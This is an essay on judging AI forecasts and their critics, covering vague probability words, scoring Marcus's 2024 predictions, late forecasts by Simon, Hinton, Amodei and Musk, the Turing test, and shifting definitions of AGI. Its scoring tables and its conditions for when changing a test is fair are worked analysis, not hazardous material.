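Marcus's tweet gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether he was 60% or 95% sure of each item. He improved on this for 2025 by sorting his predictions into high, medium and low confidence. Many predictors use words such as "likely" instead of probabilities, which help less than one might expect.

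In 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates told the government that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65%. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

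No attack came. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 20% would get 0.2² = 0.04, which is very good. A forecast of 80% would get 0.8² = 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%. So the same sentence can be a very good forecast or a poor one, depending on which of its writers explains what it meant.

Kent's remedy was a table that gave each phrase a numerical probability. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. He never persuaded his colleagues to adopt it officially. Some of them, whom he called the "poets", thought that writing about such uncertain matters could convey only a general idea, and that adding numbers made the words seem more precise than they were.

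In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials about the probabilities they attached to phrases such as "likely". The answers suggest that people agree on the meaning of some phrases but not others. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people put it within 10 points of the most common answer. "Likely" and "probably" passed easily, and 83% of the analysts placed "likely" between 60% and 80%. "Serious possibility" failed, with answers spread from roughly 25% to 95%. The policy officials also tended to give phrases lower numbers than the analysts did, so a predictor and an audience may differ even over words with an agreed meaning.

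A judge can reasonably treat "likely" as about 70% when the predictor gave no number, but has no similar default for "serious possibility" or "possible".

Words for amounts did worse than words for odds. Wark didn't ask about "modest", but he did ask about "limited" and "substantial". As a share of something, "limited" most often meant 2–10% and "substantial" 20–50%, but about a third of people said neither could be given a number. Some people took "next few years" to mean two to three years, and others up to four or five, so professional analysts would also have disagreed about the timing of the executive's legal prediction.

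This explains much of the trouble with "modest lasting corporate adoption". One commenter defended Habryka's verdict by citing surveys that found use of AI at work growing by 38% to 78% a year among businesses and lawyers. But fast growth doesn't show that adoption was high, since a practice that doubles from 2% to 4% is still rare. Marcus used a different standard when he wrote that adoption was "far more limited than most people expected". By that standard, the same level of adoption could be modest or impressive depending on how much people had expected in January.

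The phrase is also grammatically ambiguous. Habryka read it as saying that adoption would be both modest and lasting. He accepted that Marcus might instead have meant that only a modest amount of adoption would last, and that this reading was easier to defend. Nobody could have settled the prediction at the end of 2024, because a company's first year with a product can't show whether the company will keep using it. Settling it would mean going back to the companies that were using AI then and counting how many still do.

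### Giving a range of scores

Since several readings are still plausible, a judge should report more than one total. The table below scores each prediction on a strict reading, a charitable reading, and the reading that evidence from the time best supports. A score of one half means that the prediction was partly true or that nobody could settle it at the end of 2024.

| Prediction | Strict | Charitable | Best supported |
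|---|---|---|---|
| 7-10 GPT-4 level models | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No massive advance | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Very little moat | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| No solution to hallucinations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modest lasting adoption | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Modest profits, split 7-10 ways | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Total** | **3** | **6½** | **4** |

Some of these entries are debatable. "Very little moat" gets half a point on the strict reading because the literal words cover every kind of advantage, and lhl argued that the leading companies were protected by their money, computing power and distribution. If Marcus meant only that no company had technology its rivals couldn't match, which fits the rest of his list, he deserves the full point. The profits prediction gets at most half a point, even on a charitable reading, because there was so little profit to split.

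Habryka's 3.25 is near the bottom of the range and Marcus's 7 is slightly above the top. Habryka seems to have known his score was on the low side, since he wrote that 4 would be reasonable and that even 5 wouldn't be completely crazy. Someone who wants to argue for a different total can now point to the row they would change and the words in the tweet that support the change.

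## Missed deadlines, later dates and narrowed claims

Marcus expected 2024 to be a quiet year, so the argument over his tweet was about how to describe what did happen. Arguments over optimists' predictions usually start when the deadline passes and the forecast has come true only partly or not at all. The optimists or their supporters reply that the predicted event is merely late, or that they meant something narrower all along, and sometimes they are right. Their critics often remember a bigger claim than the one the optimists made.

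Most of these arguments are easier to settle if the judge grades the event, the scope and the date separately. A forecast that comes true ten years late then counts as right about the event and wrong about the date. The forecast as a whole still failed, because the date was part of it, but "right but late" tells readers more than "wrong" does and is less misleading than "basically right".

The four forecasts below are famous partly because they missed, so they are not a fair sample. The writer Benjamin Todd found in October 2026 that the forecasts of company leaders as a group had been only slightly too early.

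### Simon and Newell's ten years

In a 1957 lecture written with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made the chess forecast that Dreyfus mocked. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reproduces the text. Simon said that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years if the rules let it compete. He also predicted that in the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, another would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

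Counting from the lecture, the deadline was 1967, when Mac Hack still played at the level of a modest amateur. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the lecture rather than within ten.

Conversable Economist offers the usual defence, that the predictions are not "necessarily incorrect" and the problems were harder than Simon and Newell thought. For chess this is fair as far as the event goes. (A very strict reader could object that Deep Blue won a match against the champion and never held the title. But the clause about the rules suggests that Simon cared about how well a computer would play, not about who let it enter.)

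It is less fair to say that only the timing was wrong. Simon told his audience that he based the predictions partly on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", so the date was a large part of his claim. An error of 30 years also suggests that he misjudged the problem itself. *ComputerChess History*, written when Kasparov was still unbeaten, makes the same criticism of the forecast, saying the field had grossly underestimated how complex human thought is.

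Only some of the forecasts on the list came true late. Computers have proved important new theorems, but decades after 1967. The music forecast is hard to grade because Simon didn't say how many critics had to approve, and in 1957 he already had one "competent judge" who found a computer's music aesthetically interesting. Most theories in psychology still don't take the form of programs, so that forecast was wrong about the event as well as the date.

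Simon also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. That prediction has no deadline, so it shouldn't count against him, but his supporters can't use it to make up for the four predictions that had deadlines.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, so the forecast had two deadlines, 2021 and 2026. Many retellings leave out the ten-year hedge, but *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes it.

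The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, points out that Hinton made a prediction, that AI would take over the job of diagnosing from images, and also gave advice, which was to stop training people.

The advice has held up poorly. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, according to figures Gans quotes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists earned $571,000 on average that year, and that about a fifth of the 7,469 jobs advertised in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days. According to The Decoder, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 by 2025, while its radiology department used more than 250 AI models.

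Critics often make the mistake of using figures like these to grade the prediction as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known forecasts, lists Hinton's under "Radiologists obsolete". It counts the forecast as true only if demand for radiologists, or their number, had fallen by about 2021. But the words it quotes are about whether software would outperform radiologists, not whether radiologists would keep their jobs. American radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Under rules like that, hospitals would still be hiring radiologists even if software outperformed all of them.

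Hinton defended his prediction about radiologists in The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The narrower reading of the prediction is plausible, since Gans understood it in much the same way, but it doesn't justify the advice. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, so someone who expected software to take over that third had no good reason to tell hospitals to stop training radiologists.

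Even the narrow prediction missed its first deadline by a wide margin. In 2025 the available tools "for the most part look for one thing", as the radiology professor Charles Kahn told The New York Times. They often do that one thing very well, so Hinton deserves some credit for what he predicted, but he was wrong about its scope, because a radiologist has to notice whatever is wrong with the patient, including things nobody asked about. The ten-year version appears to have missed for the same reason. Job adverts are no substitute for a proper test of it, which would compare AI with radiologists on an ordinary day's mix of scans.

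The phrase "not the direction" also obscures a change in what Hinton was predicting. In 2016 he expected software to beat radiologists, but in 2025 he expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images, making radiologists more efficient and more accurate. The difference would matter a great deal to a student choosing a career. The 2025 forecast should have its own entry in his record, because the 2016 one will still be a miss even if the later one comes true.

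### Amodei's 90%

On 10 March 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, how AI would affect jobs. According to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He immediately added that programmers would still have to specify the app, its overall design and whether it was secure.

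Within days, Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, strengthened the claim by changing "the code" to "all the code produced", and said that the prediction could kill thousands of jobs. A photo caption on the same article dropped Amodei's "may" and had him saying that AI would be writing all code in a year.

The last possible deadline was 10 September 2025. Soon after it passed, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade the forecast, and the answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". But in October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

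Amodei said "the code" without specifying whose. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests that he was generalising from Anthropic, but he was answering a question about employment in general, and most listeners would have taken him to mean code everywhere. Narrowing the claim to code at his own company therefore deserves a swap test. Suppose a sceptic had said in March 2025 that AI would write less than half of the code by September, and later explained that this referred to code at banks. Few of Amodei's supporters would have accepted that explanation.

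The fullest check of the narrow version is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, and counted the lines of code that programmers merge into the shared codebase. AI wrote about 90% of those lines on a minority of teams, but roughly half across the company. Counting all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, would give a higher figure.

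Better numbers came later. In June 2026 Anthropic published its own count, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) and The Decoder (2026) report. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives figures from Google's chief executive and from the software company Sonar's survey of 1,149 programmers and managers. The last figure in the table comes from a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, which Cross (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*.

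| Whose code, and how counted | AI's share in 2025 | AI's share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | about 50% (October) | over 80% (May) |
| Anthropic, wider counts | closer to 90% than to 50% (October) | over 90% |
| Google, new code | 50% (autumn) | 75% (April) |
| Surveys of programmers | 42% | 47% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The two wider counts may include different things, and Sonar's 42% includes code that AI had only "significantly assisted". Still, the pattern is clear enough to judge the forecast. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of the code at companies like his, a bold prediction when Claude's share at Anthropic was in the low single digits. But he was wrong about the date, even for Anthropic, whose published figure for merged code was still "more than 80%" fourteen months after the forecast.

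If he meant everyone's code, the forecast still hasn't come true as of late 2026. Nobody has measured the whole industry, but even Google, which is well ahead of the survey averages, hadn't reached 90% in April. Amplifying (2026) examined 1,990 recent proposals to change public code on the website GitHub and found visible signs of an AI agent on 17.8% of them. The true share is higher, since much AI-written code carries no such sign.

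People at Anthropic have tended to give higher numbers when talking than the company gives in writing. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding tool Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's finance chief said "90%-plus" on a podcast, according to TechSpot. They may have been counting different things, which is a good reason to prefer the figure that comes with a definition. It is also hard to reconcile "absolutely true" in October 2025 with a share between 80% and 90% the following May.

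Some critics were unfair in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual round-up, marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. But lines are the obvious way to measure how much code somebody has written. If the measure is uninteresting, the forecast deserves less attention, but that doesn't make it false.

Amodei has since played down the measure. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion", far from 90% of a software engineer's tasks and further still from needing 90% fewer engineers. He complained that people had confused these, which they had, and his remarks about what programmers would still do support him. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also found that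 across 718 firms, gains in coding did not fully turn into more software, partly because people had to spend longer reviewing the code. But calling the criterion weak doesn't excuse missing the deadline, and if anything makes the miss a little worse, because the target was easier to meet.

Redwood Research took "three to six months" to mean about a 65% chance within six months. Since the forecast missed that deadline, its Brier score is 0.65² ≈ 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50% but well short of the worst possible score of 1. Redwood estimated that the forecast would come true after 9 to 15 months on a reasonable definition.

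The verdict also depended on when people gave it. In November 2025, two months after the deadline, new models appeared that many programmers regard as a turning point. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, quotes one who stopped writing code by hand around then after almost four decades. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) began as a calendar reminder to laugh at Amodei's forecast a year later, but it concludes that he was wrong only in that his remarks were "too facile". Anyone who graded the forecast only in September would have missed how close it came, but a person first checking it in March could easily have forgotten the September deadline.

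Amodei also forecast at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be only six to twelve months from handling most of what software engineers do. That would be a much larger change than AI writing lines of code, and the forecast isn't due until January 2027.

### Musk's moving dates

In an April 2024 interview, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, and many others reported this version. In the same interview, Musk also said that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would come "probably next year, within two years", as quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*. The first prediction was due around the end of 2025 and the second by April 2026 at the latest.

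At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* judged a similar Musk forecast "mostly false", but noted that it was hard to evaluate because AI's capabilities are jagged, meaning that the same system can be far better than people at one task and surprisingly bad at another. Musk never said whether his AI had to be better at every task or only better overall. Even on the second reading, counting the forecast as correct would be generous, since systems at the time still failed at many things that able people do routinely.

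On 31 August 2026 he posted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, printed the two forecasts one after the other and concluded that Musk had essentially just pushed back the date. (Marcus had offered him a bet each time and got no reply.)

In August, Musk moved the date and made the predicted event more demanding, though the two forecasts sound alike. The April forecast required an AI smarter overall than any one person, but such a system could still be poor at, say, editing a long film. The August forecast required an AI to be superhuman at all digital work, including film editing, and explicitly excluded anything that needs hands or robots. An AI that met the August standard would almost certainly meet the April one, but the reverse isn't true.

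Marcus would have had a stronger case with some of Musk's other statements. This list comes mainly from Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, and the 2025 entry from *2025 in AI predictions*:

| When Musk said it | What AI would be | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | better than humans at everything | 2030 to 2040 |
| April 2024 | "smarter than any one human" | around the end of 2025 |
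| 2025 | "smarter than any human at anything" | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" |
| January 2026 | smarter than any human | the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | superhuman at "anything digital" | the end of 2027 |
| September 2026 | able to "beat all fields" | the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

The January 2026 forecast is the April 2024 one with a later date. Mehta, however, describes the same history as a timeline that "keeps shrinking". It has shrunk since 2017, when Musk's dates were well over a decade away, but since 2024 the dates have slipped by about a year at a time. Both writers describe a real pattern, and each makes it look tidier by choosing where to start.

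A forecaster who learns that progress is slower than expected should move the date. But the record should keep the old forecast alongside the new one, and ideally the forecaster would say that the old one missed. Otherwise, someone who says "next year" every year will eventually be right, and people will share only that post. If AI does everything digital at a superhuman level by December 2027, Musk should get full credit for his August 2026 forecast and none for his April 2024 forecast.

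### When late is too late

The simplest way to judge whether a delay matters is to ask if the people who used the forecast would have acted differently had they known the real date. A philosopher in 1957 who wondered whether a machine could ever play championship chess got a correct answer from Simon, and the 30-year delay made little difference. An investor who backed a chess computer that was supposed to win the title by 1967 would have lost the money.

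Hinton's advice was riskier, because it concerned a decision that takes years to reverse. Specialist training in radiology often lasts five or six years in the United States. A young doctor who was about to start in 2016 would have finished around 2022, in the middle of a shortage. If AI took over all image reading in 2035, Hinton would have been right about the event, but that doctor would still have given up 13 years of very well-paid work by listening to him. A hospital that had closed its training program would be worse off, because it would need at least five or six years to replace the lost radiologists after reopening it. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries talk of replacement may still be discouraging medical students and making the shortage worse.

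Amodei's delay was much shorter, but it could still hurt someone with a short deadline. A company that cancelled its autumn 2025 hiring because it expected AI to be writing 90% of the code by September would have been short of programmers. A student choosing a four-year computer science degree that spring had no reason to care whether this happened in September or the following summer, and would have been better off taking the forecast seriously than dismissing it.

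It helps to record a delay both in months or years and as a ratio of the actual wait to the predicted one. The length of the delay shows who was harmed by relying on the date, while the ratio is better evidence of the forecaster's judgement. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long to come true as he predicted. Amodei's took between one and a half and two and a half times his outer limit of six months, if Redwood's estimate of 9 to 15 months is right. Doubling Amodei's six months would have given readers a usable forecast, but doubling Simon's figure would have given 1977, when computers were still no threat to the world champion.

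## Passed tests, raised bars and replaced tests

Simon's chess forecast eventually came true, but by 1997 many people no longer thought that a machine had to be intelligent to win at chess. Enthusiasts see this as a habit among critics, who say that a task is beyond computers and then, once a computer does it, decide that the task never mattered.

AI researchers call this the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that this wasn't thinking. People usually quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which is about how people define intelligence rather than about the research field.

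People who bring up the AI effect are usually accusing someone of moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success or failure after the result is known or clearly coming. The accusation is sometimes fair, but a test is only a measurable proxy for what people care about, and the way a machine passes it can show that the proxy was a bad one.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a 1979 prediction by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that any program able to beat a grandmaster at chess would also be able to find chess boring and prefer writing poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion but couldn't play checkers, so the forecast failed. It was then reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, but anyone who shared Hofstadter's view of chess should admit the mistake before proposing another test.

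### The questions GPT got wrong

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a set of simple prompts that had drawn wrong answers from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continued whatever text people gave it. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Another said that a water bottle had broken and all the water had come out, and GPT-2 wrote that a few drops of beer were left. Marcus called GPT-2 "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

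GPT-3 came out later that year and did much better. In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new set of failures in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, they gave GPT-3 a story in which somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and the model continued, "You are now dead."

Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, tried nine prompts from the January article and six from the August one on a newer version of GPT-3. The following year a forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported the same exercise with GPT-4.

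| Prompts | Model that had failed them | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from January 2020 | GPT-2 | 5 to 7 right | all 9 right |
| Six from August 2020 | GPT-3 | 4½ right | all 6 right |

(The forum post describes all 15 as problems that had exposed failures of GPT-3, though nine of them had exposed GPT-2. By 2025 Benjamin Todd was writing that Marcus had drawn up a new list of 15 problems for GPT-3. The number looks like Alexander's nine plus his six.)

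Alexander argued that this keeps happening. Marcus shows that a model fails at a trivial task and says the task needs real intelligence, then a bigger model of the same kind does it, and Marcus finds a slightly less trivial one. Alexander therefore expected the next failures to disappear within a year or two as well. He added that this didn't make Marcus wrong. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that matched keywords, would say hello again if someone greeted it in the middle of a long conversation. A programmer could fix that in an afternoon, and ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. Alexander's objection was that if GPT lacked some essential ingredient, Marcus's examples weren't a way to detect it.

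Davis spotted a flaw in the 2022 test. Alexander had retried only the questions that the older models got wrong. A model that answers any question correctly 60% of the time, at random, would get about 40 out of 100 questions wrong. If it were asked those 40 again, it would get about 24 right and seem to have corrected most of its mistakes, even though it hadn't changed. When Davis ran the full set of questions from the August article, he found a more modest improvement, and some answers got worse.

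This can't easily explain GPT-4's result. A model with a 60% chance on each question would get all 15 right about once in 2,000 attempts. Readers of the forum post raised a better objection, that the questions were famous by then and GPT-4 could have seen them in training. One reply was that the articles online contained GPT-3's wrong answers, which would not obviously help a model give the right ones. Another was that GPT-4 had done just as well on a couple of reworded examples. That is a small sample, but later models have made it hard to believe that the improvement was mostly memorisation.

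Marcus's lists also had a selection problem. He and Davis tried about 150 prompts on GPT-3 and published the full set online, but their article concentrated on failures. Such a list shows that a model can go badly wrong, but not how often. They had an excuse for not testing more, because OpenAI never gave them the access it had promised and they had to borrow someone else's.

### "This model fails" and "this approach cannot succeed"

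The claim that GPT-2 failed at counting trophies was true in 2020 and is still true, whatever later models can do. But a list of one model's mistakes can't establish that models built like GPT-2 will never reason reliably, because that claim is about systems nobody has built yet. Critics often move from the first claim to the second within a paragraph, and enthusiasts often respond as if refuting the second also refuted the first.

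Marcus thought Alexander had done something like this to him. Alexander had written that, according to Marcus, GPT's failures "prove that purely statistical AI is a dead end". In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had called them "evidence (not proof)". His 2020 article supports him. It says only that it was time to *consider* investing in other approaches, although it also says that the experiment of learning language from data alone had "so far" failed. Alexander said in *Open Thread 228* that he had used "proves" loosely, and he changed the word.

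The exchange produced something more useful than the correction, because both men gave probabilities. They estimated the chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a human across the board, without another big change in how researchers build AI. Marcus said 10% and Alexander said 40%. So they agreed that a big change was more likely than not, which few readers of the essays would have guessed. (Whether later models contain such a change, and whether it favours the symbolic methods that Marcus recommends, is a separate dispute.)

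Marcus also denied that he had been moving the goalposts. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he accepted that many individual answers had improved but said that the general problems remained, including those with physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He pointed out that he and Davis had described these problems in a 2019 book, which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2.

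That is a decent answer to the charge that he invents a new objection each time. But "physical reasoning" has no pass mark, so a critic can keep raising the objection as long as a model gives a single silly answer. People give silly answers too. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. As a solution, a reader of the GPT-4 post suggested that if a whole class of problems really stays hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark on which models keep doing badly year after year.

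It also helps to check whether the two sides expect different results. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander turned him down because he expected the same, so finding them could not have shown which of them was right about the approach.

The psychologist Steven Pinker kept the two claims apart better than most. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do, but argued that it still wasn't a path to unlimited intelligence. As a supporting example, he wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, and he explained this by saying that the program had no way to represent intentions. People now use its successors for both, so he needs either a different explanation or an argument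 that the successors do represent intentions.

A similar confusion arose in February 2025, after Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for tables of facts about American states and Canadian provinces. He found mistakes and treated them as a reason to doubt the excitement about AGI. Todd complained that the free version ran on GPT-4o, which was nine months old, and that o1, available for $20 a month, made none of the mistakes when he tried the questions. He admitted, though, that he had run out of patience and asked about the vowels in the names of states, where Marcus had asked about provinces. Marcus's test was reasonable evidence of what a person with a free account would get that week, but weak evidence about the best systems of the time and even weaker evidence about what AI could ever do.

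### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

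In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported the first convincing pass of the Turing test. According to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), they recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform, and randomly assigned each person to be either a judge or a human the judges would talk to. A judge chatted with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, on a split screen. Some of the AI models got only basic instructions, while others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers later ran 15-minute conversations with 205 new people.

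| System | Instructions | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 21% | not tested |

A machine that judges couldn't tell from a person would score 50%, so with the persona GPT-4.5 did better than the real humans. Turing's own forecast set a lower bar. If judges are right no more than 70% of the time, the machine has to fool them at least 30% of the time, and both newer models managed that even without the persona. Turing was right about the event and about 25 years early. (His forecast about how people would talk has done worse. Plenty of people still contradict anyone who says that machines think.)

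In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus argued that the bar was artificially low, that the model needed coaching, and that the test measures human gullibility rather than intelligence. He added that ChatGPT had lost to ELIZA without the persona. Without it, GPT-4o did lose to ELIZA by two percentage points, but GPT-4.5 won comfortably.

Marcus had made the same complaint in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman won a Turing test contest by posing as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. His complaint therefore may not be an example of the AI effect, although it looks like one. Goostman mostly dodged questions. In a conversation that Marcus later discussed in Scientific American, it said a camel has "Something between 2 and 4" legs. Marcus proposed replacing the Turing test with a "comprehension challenge", in which a program would watch a television show and answer questions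 about it. Others had reached similar conclusions earlier, some of them because of ELIZA. In *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, the philosopher Peter Millican told Communications of the ACM that ELIZA had shown people were much easier to deceive than anyone had thought.

The researchers reinterpreted the test too. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the test began as a way to ask whether machines could rival human intelligence, but "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". He had good reason to say this, based on how the machines won. Most judges made small talk. They tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a real person, so a machine that can answer almost anything has to hide that ability to pass.

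The most sensible response came from a reader of *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a forum post with the study's abstract. The reader had tried the researchers' website, picked out the human in two questions, and wanted a much tougher test before anyone declared a pass. Somebody then quoted Turing's original terms. The reader had not realised how lenient they were, and conceded that AI had passed, but kept the tougher test as a way of judging whether AGI had arrived. Another commenter objected that on Turing's terms ELIZA would have passed in 1966. The study suggests otherwise, since ELIZA fell short of 30%. (The reply that commenter got was a demand for evidence of ELIZA fooling 70% of people, more than twice what Turing's forecast required.)

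### What counts as AGI

Advocates of AI also change their tests. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". By September 2026 he had called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

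That same month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there" alongside another of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, systems that are generally smarter than humans. But Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

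Astra would have difficulty meeting the charter's definition. A good deal of economically valuable work is physical, so a model that operates a computer would have to beat people at nearly everything else. Brockman's evidence was largely about work on a screen, such as spreadsheets, forms and web pages. "Generally smarter" is easier to satisfy because it is less precise, and no result could show that a machine had fallen short of a spiritual concept. If a sceptic had predicted that AGI would not arrive before 2030, then seen a machine do most paid work better than people and replied that AGI was really a spiritual concept, OpenAI's supporters would not have accepted that reply.

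Some of the replies to Brockman were no more careful. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but one odd failure is weak evidence about a system's general ability. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubted that Astra was AGI because the term has no stable definition. That is a good reason to say that nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI, and it counts equally against a confident no.

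*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes four incompatible definitions of AGI, based on economic value, efficiency at learning, a profile of mental abilities, and the power to speed up research. It argues that if AGI had arrived, the disagreement would have stopped. The history of the Turing test suggests that this is too optimistic. Turing gave a number and a time limit, and people still argued about whether a machine had passed and what passing meant. With four definitions in use, people would disagree regardless of whether AGI had arrived.

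Brockman also announced that a test called ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that it could no longer measure progress. In this test, a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. So Brockman's claim holds for one of the two setups. The test's makers called the result meaningful progress but said they were not claiming that Astra was AGI.

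### When changing the test is fair

One reader of the GPT-4 post defended critics who keep finding new tests. Nobody has an exact account of what makes human intelligence so flexible, the reader argued, so people can only keep looking for important abilities that a machine lacks. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it needs some rules, because otherwise no machine could ever satisfy the critic. A change of test is fair to the extent that:

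1. The person announced it, or explained what was wrong with the old test, before the result was known.
2. The reason for it would be just as good if the other side had won.
3. The person records the result of the old test plainly.
4. The person describes a result on the new test that would change their mind.

People can be forgiven for missing the first condition when they learned something from the result itself, as they did from Deep Blue's narrowness. The third condition then matters more, because they are correcting a mistake and should say so.

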